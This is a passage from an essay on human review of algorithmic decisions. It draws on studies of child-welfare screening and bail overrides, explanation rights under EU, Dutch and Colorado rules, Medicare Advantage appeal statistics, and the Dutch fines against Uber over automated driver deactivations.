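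De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After an investigation, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases whose displayed score had been too low, against 15 per cent of the others. Workers had evidently identified families in greater need, even though the displayed scores did not single them out.

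The reviewers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. The system flagged some cases as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Reviewers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Outside the top band of scores, overestimates had little effect on their decisions.

The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct entries. A worker who formed her own view from these would have overridden a wrong score without suspecting an error. This is good news for deployers, because reviewers can correct errors nobody has warned them about, as long as they have another source of facts.

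De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Staff who join later may not have that skill. The tool didn't show reasons for its score. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

This kind of error was unusually easy to correct, because anyone who looked could see that a family with a long history was not new to the agency. The error in the bookkeeper's case is harder to correct because no record would reveal it. The study also measured success mostly against the corrected score, which can itself be wrong about a family, and it could not show what happened to children whose cases nobody investigated.

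### Leniency for some defendants

Kentucky's bail reform shows that overrides can do harm even when the advice is lenient. Before June 2011, judges there could see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. The reform added a recommendation not to demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk.

An early study by the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode this advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. According to Pruss's summary, the tool widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues, citing the same study, attribute the gap both to these overrides and to judges following the advice more often in counties with more white residents. That difference between counties could widen the gap even if every judge treated everyone in her own courtroom alike.

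An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this disparity, because it arose after the algorithm made its recommendation. Overrides sometimes reduce disparities, too. Pruss cites research finding that Allegheny hotline workers reduced the gap between Black and white children that the algorithm would have produced. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but they also spared young people some of the longer sentences the tool would have led to.

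Deployers can look for such patterns without knowing whether any single override was right. The employment service could compare how often caseworkers gave a course to men and to women who scored between 20 and 25 per cent. Management could use a gap to decide which files to read, but the gap would not prove prejudice, since the caseworkers may know something relevant that differs between the groups.

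### Blame and feedback

Reviewers may also decide whether to override based on the consequences for themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) uses the Kentucky reform to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk prediction. Near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, even though judges had the same information about risk as before. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it.

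If that is right, some of the judges' earlier strictness came from self-protection rather than private information. The same motive can also make judges more likely to follow advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public attention had made the judges more obedient without making their decisions more accurate.

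To improve, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. In laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told after each case whether they had been right, and considerably worse when they were not. Real reviewers rarely get feedback this quickly. A bail judge may wait months, and in the city with the 62 judges, the judge who handled a new arrest was usually not the one who had released the defendant.

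Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges regularly about the characteristics of people who committed misconduct after release. But a judge who hears only about these failures could learn to detain too many people, because nobody can tell her which people she detained needlessly. She should also hear about the people she released against the algorithm's advice who committed no misconduct. The employment service could likewise send each caseworker a yearly list of her overrides, with the results a year later. The list could also include the results of similar people whose recommendations she did not change, for comparison.

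### From risk scores to language models

Most of this research concerns simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the risk assessments in use mostly rely on older statistical methods, and many just add up points for a handful of recorded facts. Such a tool leaves out a lot, so an attentive reviewer has many opportunities to improve on it.

A language model could read the whole file, including the caseworker's notes on the bookkeeper's father. Anything written down would then no longer be information that only the reviewer has, and useful overrides would depend more on what people say in conversation. The judges who decided from a written report would probably have had even less to add. Reviewers may also find a page of fluent reasons harder to resist than a bare number, which the hotline workers could compare with their own view of the family.

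All the measurement problems would carry over to language models, and some would get worse. A bail score predicts one event, and a court can record whether it happened. If a language model recommends counselling in a letter that weighs the bookkeeper's age, her father and the local job market, the service has no single result to check the advice or the override against. The finding that 90 per cent of judges did worse than a points score therefore gives little guidance on how caseworkers would do against a language model. The weaker judges' harmful habits, such as reacting to yesterday's shocking case, had little to do with the kind of tool they used, so there is no obvious reason to expect those habits to disappear.

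### Discretion only for reviewers with a good record

If some reviewers improve on the algorithm and others make it worse, the deployer could let only the first group override it. The figures for the 62 judges give a rough idea of the benefit. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the better group. Since the overall average was 2.4 points higher, the better group must have handled about 22 per cent of the cases.

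| Who may override | Misconduct compared with the algorithm alone | Per 10,000 people released |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 2.4 points higher | 240 more |
| Nobody | Equal | 0 |
| Only the better group | 0.3 points lower | About 33 fewer |

Almost all of the gain comes from stopping overrides by the weaker judges. Letting the better judges continue prevents about 33 further cases of misconduct, and that figure is probably too high, because some judges will be in the better group by luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a one-point difference between two judges in the first half predicted a difference of about 0.7 points in the second. If the better group moved towards the average to the same extent, its advantage would shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.3, and it would prevent about 6 cases instead of 33.

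On accuracy alone, this city had a strong case for limiting overrides but only a weak case for exempting the best judges from those limits. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, which is a further argument for exempting them. The view that a person should answer for decisions about liberty also supports an exemption, regardless of error rates.

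Picking out the right judges is harder than it looks from the table. A typical judge in the study had about 600 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, chance can move her result by about 3 percentage points either way, which is more than the average gap between judge and algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on.

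The employment service would have even less evidence. Suppose each of its 200 caseworkers makes 20 overrides, and the service can somehow tell which ones were right. If every override were no better than a coin toss, about 11 or 12 caseworkers would still get at least 14 out of 20 right, and management might reward them for skill they do not have. Planting errors in case files is a quicker test, but it only shows whether caseworkers catch mistakes that are visible in the file.

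A more serious objection is that whoever grants the right to override also decides what counts as a good record. If the service counts jobs within three months, the caseworker who gave the bookkeeper her course will have a poor record and may lose her right to override, while a colleague who overrides only to raise the three-month figure will keep hers. After a few years, the remaining reviewers would all share management's aim, and their approval would no longer be much of a check on it. The deployer would not have to forbid any particular override or threaten anyone. A deployer worried that reviewers will replace its values with their own, as in the model of Tschiatschek and colleagues, would welcome this, but the affected person would lose the reviewers most likely to take her side.

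The service could reduce this danger by having an outside body set and publish the measure, with results for affected people alongside the service's own target. It should also let caseworkers see and dispute their records. A caseworker who has lost her discretion cannot show that she has improved, because she no longer makes overrides. The service could record what she would have decided and let her decision stand in a small random sample of cases, which would also allow a fair comparison with the algorithm.

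The bookkeeper should not lose her course because the system assigned her to a caseworker without the right to override. The service could let any caseworker refer a file to a colleague who has that right, with a sentence on the missing fact. That colleague would then learn about the day-care place, and the service would have a written reason to check. But colleagues who receive these files would see an unusual mix of cases, so the service could no longer compare their results directly with anyone else's.

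It may be easier to restrict certain kinds of override than to restrict certain caseworkers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of New York bail decisions in which an algorithm replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. This clearly improved on the judges alone, while the benefit of replacing all their decisions depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct. Similarly, the service could let any caseworker override because of a specific fact missing from the form, but require a second opinion when she has only a general impression. The service can check the reason for an override within a week, but would have to wait years for enough results to judge the caseworker.

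## What each party knows, and how that shifts control

Anyone who wants to check a caseworker's reason for an override needs access to the fact behind it. The caseworker knows about the day-care place, which management has never heard of, but may not know why management set the threshold at 25 per cent. Each party needs the right information to use its authority well, and a party that holds information the others need can influence their decisions.

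The table shows who knows what in the bookkeeper's case if the service publishes nothing and the caseworker's screen shows only the score and the recommendation. "Could find out" means that a party could learn something with realistic effort, such as by asking a colleague or running a test.

| | Developer | Deployer | Reviewer | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's aim | Knows | Knows, can withhold | Could find out from management | Could find out if the service answers |
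| Training data | Knows, can withhold | Knows the records it supplied, could find out the rest | Does not know | Does not know |
| Error rates by group | Could find out, can withhold | Could find out, can withhold | Does not know | Does not know |
| Threshold | Knows | Knows, can withhold | Could find out from management | Could find out if the service answers |
| Person's circumstances | Does not know | Knows what is on the form | Could find out by asking her | Knows, can withhold |
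| Reviewer's reasons | Does not know | Could find out if it logs them | Knows, can withhold | Could find out if the letter gives them |
| Pattern across cases | Could find out if the service shares data | Could find out, can withhold | Knows her own cases | Knows one case |

The deployer is in the strongest position, because it can learn something about every row and controls much of what reaches caseworkers and the public. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's exam algorithm in 2020, for example, the regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS.

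The bookkeeper can also withhold information. Nobody at the service will hear about the day-care place, or a cash job she would rather keep quiet, unless she tells them.

In practice, deployers often know less than the table suggests. The Dutch data protection regulator questioned a sample of 29 debt collection agencies, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). Some use algorithms to estimate whether a debtor will pay. Welingelichte Kringen's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports that the regulator saw a real chance that agencies were taking unlawful, fully automated decisions without realising it. Companies also often depend on suppliers for such software, so they have too little control over its risks, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond gaat bedrijfsleven helpen bij gebruik algoritmes*. An employment service that never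 asks its developer for error rates also has too little control over the risks of its software.

### Error or policy?

Suppose the caseworker's next client is a man who also scores 22 per cent. His form is accurate, he has been out of work for six years, and management wants people in his position to have counselling before a course. The two cases look identical on the screen, even though the recommendation for him is what management intended and the bookkeeper's is based on an outdated entry.

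One recommendation is a mistake and the other follows a policy. To tell which is which, the caseworker needs the entries behind the score and the reason for the threshold. Without that information, she might override both, which corrects the mistake but defies the policy, or override neither, which leaves the mistake in place.

Better predictions would not make up for a reviewer not knowing management's goals. Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a reviewer who can predict perfectly how much training would improve each person's job prospects. If management only wants as many people in work as possible, she can choose whom to train by applying a cut-off to those predictions. But management may also want to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications, and unless she knows this, she will give training places to the wrong people.

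They suggest showing reviewers examples of cases in which management would expect an override. One example could be "The applicant has found care for a relative." This would require very little of the service, and caseworkers and job seekers could then hold management to those examples.

### Two hundred overrides without reasons

Suppose the service's log for the year contains 200 overrides and records only the case number, the recommendation and the final decision for each. In 120 of them, the caseworker had learned a relevant fact that was missing from the form. In 50 she preferred a younger applicant, and in 30 she clicked the wrong button. Management can't use the log to distinguish these cases, so restricting overrides would lose the 120 good ones, while leaving them alone would keep the 80 bad ones.

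Tschiatschek and colleagues propose inferring a reviewer's values from her decisions and comparing them with management's. This would probably expose a strong preference for younger applicants, but it could not show whether the bookkeeper had found day care. They also suggest interviewing reviewers who change many recommendations. Those interviews are worth doing, although a caseworker may not remember months later why she changed a recommendation.

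It is easier to record the reason at the time. In August 2026, Colorado's Department of Law proposed rules that would require this when someone asks for a human review. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), a business would have to keep the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, and a written justification for her decision to approve, modify or override the output. Agreeing with the output would therefore not reduce her paperwork. But these records would cover only requested reviews, and most of the 200 overrides in the example would fall outside them.

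A written reason can also be false. A caseworker who prefers younger applicants may give "highly motivated" as her reason 50 times. Management could at least notice the repetition and ask her what those applicants had done to show motivation.

### One refusal proves little

The bookkeeper may suspect that the service gives women fewer courses than men. Suppose she is right, and 24 per cent of women and 36 per cent of men get one, as in the earlier example of the two regional offices. Her refusal fits these figures, but it would fit equal rates just as well.

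Asking her friends would not help much, because she would need the results of about 225 women and 225 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size with a standard statistical test. An association of job seekers might collect that many letters in a year, whereas the service has all 10,000 results in a database and could do the calculation in an afternoon. Finding the gap would give the association grounds to demand an explanation, although the gap alone would not prove discrimination.

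PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application a lender automatically rejected. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

He didn't need other people's results because the lender had used sex and language directly. Many systems instead use facts that correlate with sex, such as years of part-time work. An explanation would then mention only part-time work, and only the results of many applicants could reveal the effect on women.

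Regulators may not see the pattern either. In its latest AI report, the Dutch regulator complained that organisations record and share too few incidents for others to learn from them, according to Techzine's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens waarschuwt voor AI-risico's*.

### Four things to explain

Tschiatschek and colleagues separate "explaining the algorithm" into explaining the prediction, the recommendation, the treatment after review, and the resulting change in society. Their paper covers what managers and reviewers need, and the table adds what the bookkeeper would need to object.

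| Object of explanation | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Her age and care duties lower her chance of a job to 22 per cent | Caseworker and bookkeeper, to find a wrong entry |
| Recommendation | A score below 25 per cent leads to counselling | Caseworker and bookkeeper, to separate error from policy |
| Treatment after review | The caseworker confirmed counselling because she knew of no day-care place | Management, to understand its reviewers; caseworkers, to apply management's aims; bookkeeper, to answer the reason |
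| Change in society | Fewer women over 50 will have work in three years | Management and caseworkers, to see where their decisions lead |

Most technical methods explain only the prediction and the recommendation. One of them, SHAP, divides a score among the facts that produced it. Suppose the average job seeker has a 40 per cent chance of finding work within three months. SHAP might attribute −8 points to the bookkeeper's age, −7 to her care duties, −5 to the local job market and +2 to her education, which brings her chance to 22 per cent.

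A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have changed the result. Without care duties, her score would be 31 per cent and the algorithm would recommend a course. SHAP attributes 7 points to her care duties and the counterfactual attributes 9, because SHAP compares her with an average that already includes other people with care duties. Both figures are correct, but only the counterfactual directly shows her which entry to dispute.

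Neither method explains what happens after the recommendation. Management needs to know how caseworkers respond to it, and caseworkers need to know what management wants to achieve, including effects that take years to appear. For example, if the service keeps giving courses to people who would do well anyway, its records will fill up with their successes, and the next algorithm may rate everyone else even lower.

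For these long-term effects, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest forecasts, such as a chart of employment by age group under different assumptions about what reviewers do. They stress that such forecasts are uncertain and that the service would have to say so. Such a chart would still help a city council or parliament that has to approve the system, since it shows the expected result of the software and the caseworkers together.

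### When an explanation makes errors harder to catch

Explanations should help reviewers notice mistakes, but they can also make a recommendation more persuasive. Bansal and others (2021), cited by Tschiatschek and colleagues, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, correct or not.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is easy to overlook. The algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a caseworker accepts 85 per cent of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones. She therefore decides 78 cases correctly, 68 by accepting correct recommendations and 10 by rejecting wrong ones. Explanations make her 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation.

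| Per 100 cases (invented numbers) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected, of 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions in total | 78 | 84 |

The explanations have made the caseworker worse at catching the algorithm's mistakes, which is her job. Accuracy has improved only because she overrides the algorithm less often. A trial that measured only accuracy would make the explanations look like a success, so the service should separately measure how often reviewers accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

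Experience does not necessarily protect a reviewer from bad advice. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50 with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. The study looked at suggestions, not explanations of them, so it supports the point only indirectly.

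The confidence scores the EDPS recommends could help with unclear images, but they would not help the bookkeeper's caseworker. An algorithm with no data on day care can give the bookkeeper's result just as high a confidence score as the result of someone whose form is up to date.

Green had already surveyed the research and found that explanations do not reliably improve oversight. But the type of explanation probably matters. If the screen shows "care duties: yes", the caseworker can ask whether that is still true. A paragraph on why carers struggle to find work gives her nothing to check and makes the low score sound sensible.

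Language models can produce such paragraphs for every case. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator's 2026 draft guidance on explanation rejects asking a language model to explain itself. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it arrived at it. This hardly matters for arithmetic, which anyone can check. But a justification for refusing the bookkeeper could sound convincing even if the model had relied on her age.

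### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European judgment on what deployers must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

CK asked for an explanation. The agency gave her a score, said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it considered the agency's duty fulfilled, although the agency had provided nothing new.

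A second Austrian court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the formula against other results.

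There was good reason to let her check, because the information the agency had given her suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

In February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, the EU's judges ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which data it used, and the company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. They also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal.

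The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as their scores. The Court of Justice also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

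CK would understand a counterfactual more easily than a formula, but she could not verify it. If the agency told her that a longer stay at the same address would have changed the result, she would have to believe it. With the expert's list, she or someone helping her could have done the calculation. The judgment therefore leaves much of the checking to authorities and courts, which helps her only if they have time and expertise.

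The right also applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. If a caseworker genuinely reviews the bookkeeper's case, the service may not owe the bookkeeper this explanation. She may then learn less about the algorithm because a human reviewed her case, at least until the AI Act's separate right to an explanation clearly applies.

### The Dutch draft on explanation

The Dutch regulator published draft guidance for comment in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to provide two explanations for automated decisions. The general explanation, normally available before the decision, covers the kinds of data the organisation may use and their overall weight. The personal explanation, available on request, covers the data used in the individual case, the weight of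 each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how these led to the decision.

If the employment service dropped its caseworkers and came under these rules, the bookkeeper would learn before she submitted the form that care duties count. After the refusal, she could ask for her score and the steps that led from it to counselling. The organisation has one month to answer and can take two more in complex cases, according to PPC Land. The answer could come too late for a service that wants people to find work within three months.

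The draft also covers wording. A sentence such as "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" is useless to a rejected borrower. The regulator prefers a plain statement that the lender refused the loan and that the amount requested had the most influence. It recommends a short first layer that also tells people their rights, with the details one click away. This seems sensible, since PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five people in a Dutch survey did not know they could ask for human intervention.

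Some systems are much easier to explain than others. The draft gives the example of a formula for house prices in Groningen:

price = 100,000 + 5,000 × floor area in square metres

Every additional square metre adds 5,000 euros, whatever the size of the house. In an opaque model, the effect of one fact may depend on dozens of others and may even change direction. The regulator thinks no existing technique explains such models well enough for automated decisions. It also cites a study that found no available technique yet explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. Before deploying a model, organisations must therefore find out whether they will be able to explain it. The regulator planned to publish the final guidance later in 2026, according to the programme for CPDP's May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

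### Version numbers and technical files

Colorado's proposed rules would require employers to give affected people information about an AI tool that materially influences an important decision, such as hiring. According to Duane Morris, employers would have to make available the tool's make, model and version number, the types of personal data that go into it, and the original and intermediary sources of those data. After an adverse decision, they would also have to describe the tool's reasoning and main factors, and the relative roles of the tool and the human reviewers.

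Knowing a tool's version number could help people find a pattern that no single employer could see in its own files. If 30 rejected applicants at 12 companies discover that the same version of the same tool assessed all of them, they can compare their results, or a lawyer or journalist can do it for them. Knowing where the data came from helps an applicant correct an error at its source, so that it does not reappear in her next application.

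An affected person who knows what the tool and the human reviewer each did can see which decision to challenge. If the tool ranked 400 job applicants and a recruiter read only the top 20 applications, an applicant ranked 150th should question the ranking, because the recruiter never read her application.

The developer may have information that even the deployer lacks, so the EU's AI Act requires the developer to document high-risk systems. Under Article 11, the developer must prepare a technical file before putting the system on the market, so that authorities can assess whether it complies with the law. Under Article 13, the developer must also give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The employment service would then not have to rely on the developer's goodwill to learn about error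 rates by group. The bookkeeper would get neither document, and would benefit only if the service or an authority read them and acted.

These duties apply to uses such as employment services from December 2027, and only if a system counts as high-risk AI. Joost van der Burgt, who leads AI supervision at the Dutch regulator, said in Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP* that some organisations register AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which face less strict rules. He added that this might be unintentional.

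### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Deployers worry that people who know how a system works will exploit it. If job seekers learn that ticking "care duties" lowers their score by nine points, some who are the only carer for a parent will leave the box empty. The scores would then be less accurate for everyone.

The risk of gaming depends on the entry. The bookkeeper cannot make herself younger, and the service can ask for proof of a qualification. If she learns payroll software to raise her score, she has done what the service wants. The worry is more justified in fraud detection, where many people would soon claim 899 euros if they knew that claims above 900 were flagged. But the service could keep that figure secret and still tell a claimant which data it used. According to Hogan Lovells, the Dutch draft similarly lets an organisation limit an explanation because of a concrete risk of gaming,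 but not because of a general concern. The organisation must tell the person that it has left something out and why.

Developers also have reason to keep their formulas secret, since a competitor could copy one that took years to build. Even partial disclosure can reveal the formula. If a score is a weighted sum of ten facts plus a constant, anyone who knows the exact scores and entries of eleven suitably different people can calculate all the weights. The expert's list in CK's case would have carried this risk, even without the formula. A single counterfactual reveals far less, and a court can examine the rest in private. A developer that sells to a public service can also expect tougher terms than one that sells to a bank, because job seekers cannot switch to another provider and the service can refuse to buy a system that it is not allowed to explain.

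Explanations also take up staff time. The Dutch regulator replies that they can prevent needless objections, because people who know what counts can better judge their chances. But the time saved may be less than the time spent. Suppose 1,000 job seekers a year ask for a personal explanation and each takes an employee 15 minutes, or 250 hours in all. If an objection takes two hours to handle, the explanations must prevent 125 objections to make up for that time. Some explanations will instead prompt objections, because a job seeker who discovers a wrong entry now has a reason to object. Handling that objection takes two hours, but the service also learns that the entry was wrong.

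Much of the cost of explaining decisions depends on which model the deployer buys. If the model is a short formula, software can fill in an explanation with the bookkeeper's entries, her score and the threshold, and an employee only has to answer questions. If the model is opaque, the deployer may have to pay specialists for explanations that still do not satisfy the regulator. The deployer should consider this expense, along with any difference in accuracy, when it compares the two models.

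## What happens when a decision is challenged, and who answers for it

An explanation that reveals a wrong entry helps the bookkeeper only if she objects, and most people who are refused never do. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, where insurers must report how many refusals people appeal and how the appeals end.

### A thousand refusals

Medicare is the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. These insurers require patients to get approval before receiving expensive care, which is called prior authorisation. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers decided 52.8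 million requests in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals.

| Per 1,000 refusals in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Not appealed | 885 |

Appealed refusals are not a random sample, so the 80.7 per cent success rate does not show that 714 of the 885 unappealed refusals were also wrong. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, patients appeal 90 of these and 25 of the 850 correct ones, and the insurer decides every appeal correctly. The success rate is then 78 per cent, close to the real figure, but only 60 of the 885 unappealed refusals, or 7 per cent, are wrong. The error rate could also be higher among unappealed refusals than among appealed ones, since the sickest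 patients may have the strongest cases and no energy to appeal.

To find out how many refusals are wrong, someone has to check a random sample. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (US HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) did this with 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. After cases that did not qualify were removed, coding experts and doctors read the files. An estimated 13 per cent of refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Within three months, insurers had reversed some of these refusals, equal to only 3 per cent of all refusals.

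Out of 1,000 refusals, about 130 were probably wrong by Medicare's own rules, and about 100 of those still stood three months later. If the same rate held in 2024, about 410,000 of that year's refusals were probably wrong and stayed in place. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and new federal rules on insurers' criteria took effect in between. Still, 100 per 1,000 is far below the 714 per 1,000 one would estimate from the success rate of appeals.

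Among the sampled requests that met Medicare's rules, insurers reversed every refusal that someone appealed. But winning took time, and one cancer patient waited five weeks for a scan that doctors needed to determine the stage of the disease.

A reversal does not always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also prefer to reverse a refusal to avoid that review.

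The same analysis summarises two newer reports by the inspectors on care after a hospital stay. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65 per cent | 36 per cent | 36 per cent | 130 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54 per cent | 31 per cent | 43 per cent | 133 |
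| Skilled nursing facility | 12 per cent | 18 per cent | 95 per cent | 171 |

Across the three types of care, appeals succeed less often where they are more common. This may be because the additional appeals are weaker, but three types of care are too few to establish this, and insurers may simply handle nursing-facility requests badly the first time. naviHealth, whose staff had worked under targets for the length of patients' stays, processed half of the nursing-facility requests in June 2024. Insurers later overturned 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*.

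None of these figures measures automated decisions alone. Insurers use AI to review requests but don't have to report which refusals it influenced, and clinical staff also review prior authorisation requests. Most of the wrong refusals in the 2019 sample happened because insurers applied stricter criteria than Medicare's or demanded documents they did not need. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people contest a large organisation's decisions than of how often algorithms err.

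The route of an appeal seems to matter. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans from the public insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends refusals upheld on appeal to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the inspectors' suggestion that this makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal, although the three types of plan also differ in their patients and services. The 2025 data don't include the number of appeals, so 2024 is still the latest year for which the calculation per 1,000 refusals is possible.

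The employment service could likewise forward every objection it rejects to the ombudsman. To find mistakes in refusals that no one challenges, it would have to follow the inspectors' example and have someone outside the service reread, say, 250 of them a year. One insurer learned from the inspectors' request for data that its system had picked the wrong tax number for a clinic and refused to pay. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

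### Uber and the 171 drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL, the complaint covered what Uber told drivers about their data, its transfers of that data outside the EU, and automated decisions to shut drivers out of the app. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, had helped the drivers request data about these decisions (Toby Sterling, Reuters, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The Dutch regulator took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

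In December 2023 the regulator fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers properly, and in July 2024 it fined the company another 290 million for the data transfers. In August 2026 it issued a third fine, of 824,990,000 euros, over the deactivations.

The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had blocked drivers with no human involved. The software temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud, for example when it calculated that a driver had taken a detour to raise the fare or had accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The regulator concluded that these blocks broke the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European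 Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes an important part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about 6.5 million euros for each of those drivers, but the 126 leave out the other four years in question and everyone the software suspended temporarily. The fine also depends heavily on the company's size. PPC Land (2026) puts it at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, when the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

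Uber has appealed. No court had made a final decision as of 8 October 2026, the date of the latest status given by the European Data Protection Board. For permanent deactivations, the court will have to consider whether a reviewer really made the decision. It could ask how long employees had each driver's file open and how often they kept a driver whom the software had marked for removal. Uber's point that suspensions were brief raises the separate question of whether a few days without income affect a driver significantly enough for the ban to apply.

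Each driver already had the right not to be subject to such a decision, but had no way to show that nobody had looked at his case. A driver cannot tell from a blocked account whether a person or a program blocked it. The drivers' organisations combined the requests of more than 170 people and knew which authority to approach. The regulator could then demand Uber's internal records and impose a penalty large enough to matter to a company of that size. The single complaint has so far led to three fines totalling about 1.1 billion euros.

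The decision on deactivations also came six years after the complaint. A driver whom the software blocked in early 2018 had waited more than eight years by then, and he gets none of the fine, which goes to the state. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation. Current drivers have benefited more because Uber changed its practice, but a blocked driver who cannot pay next month's rent needs the two-week review that the Platform Work Directive provides for.

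### The person nearest the machine

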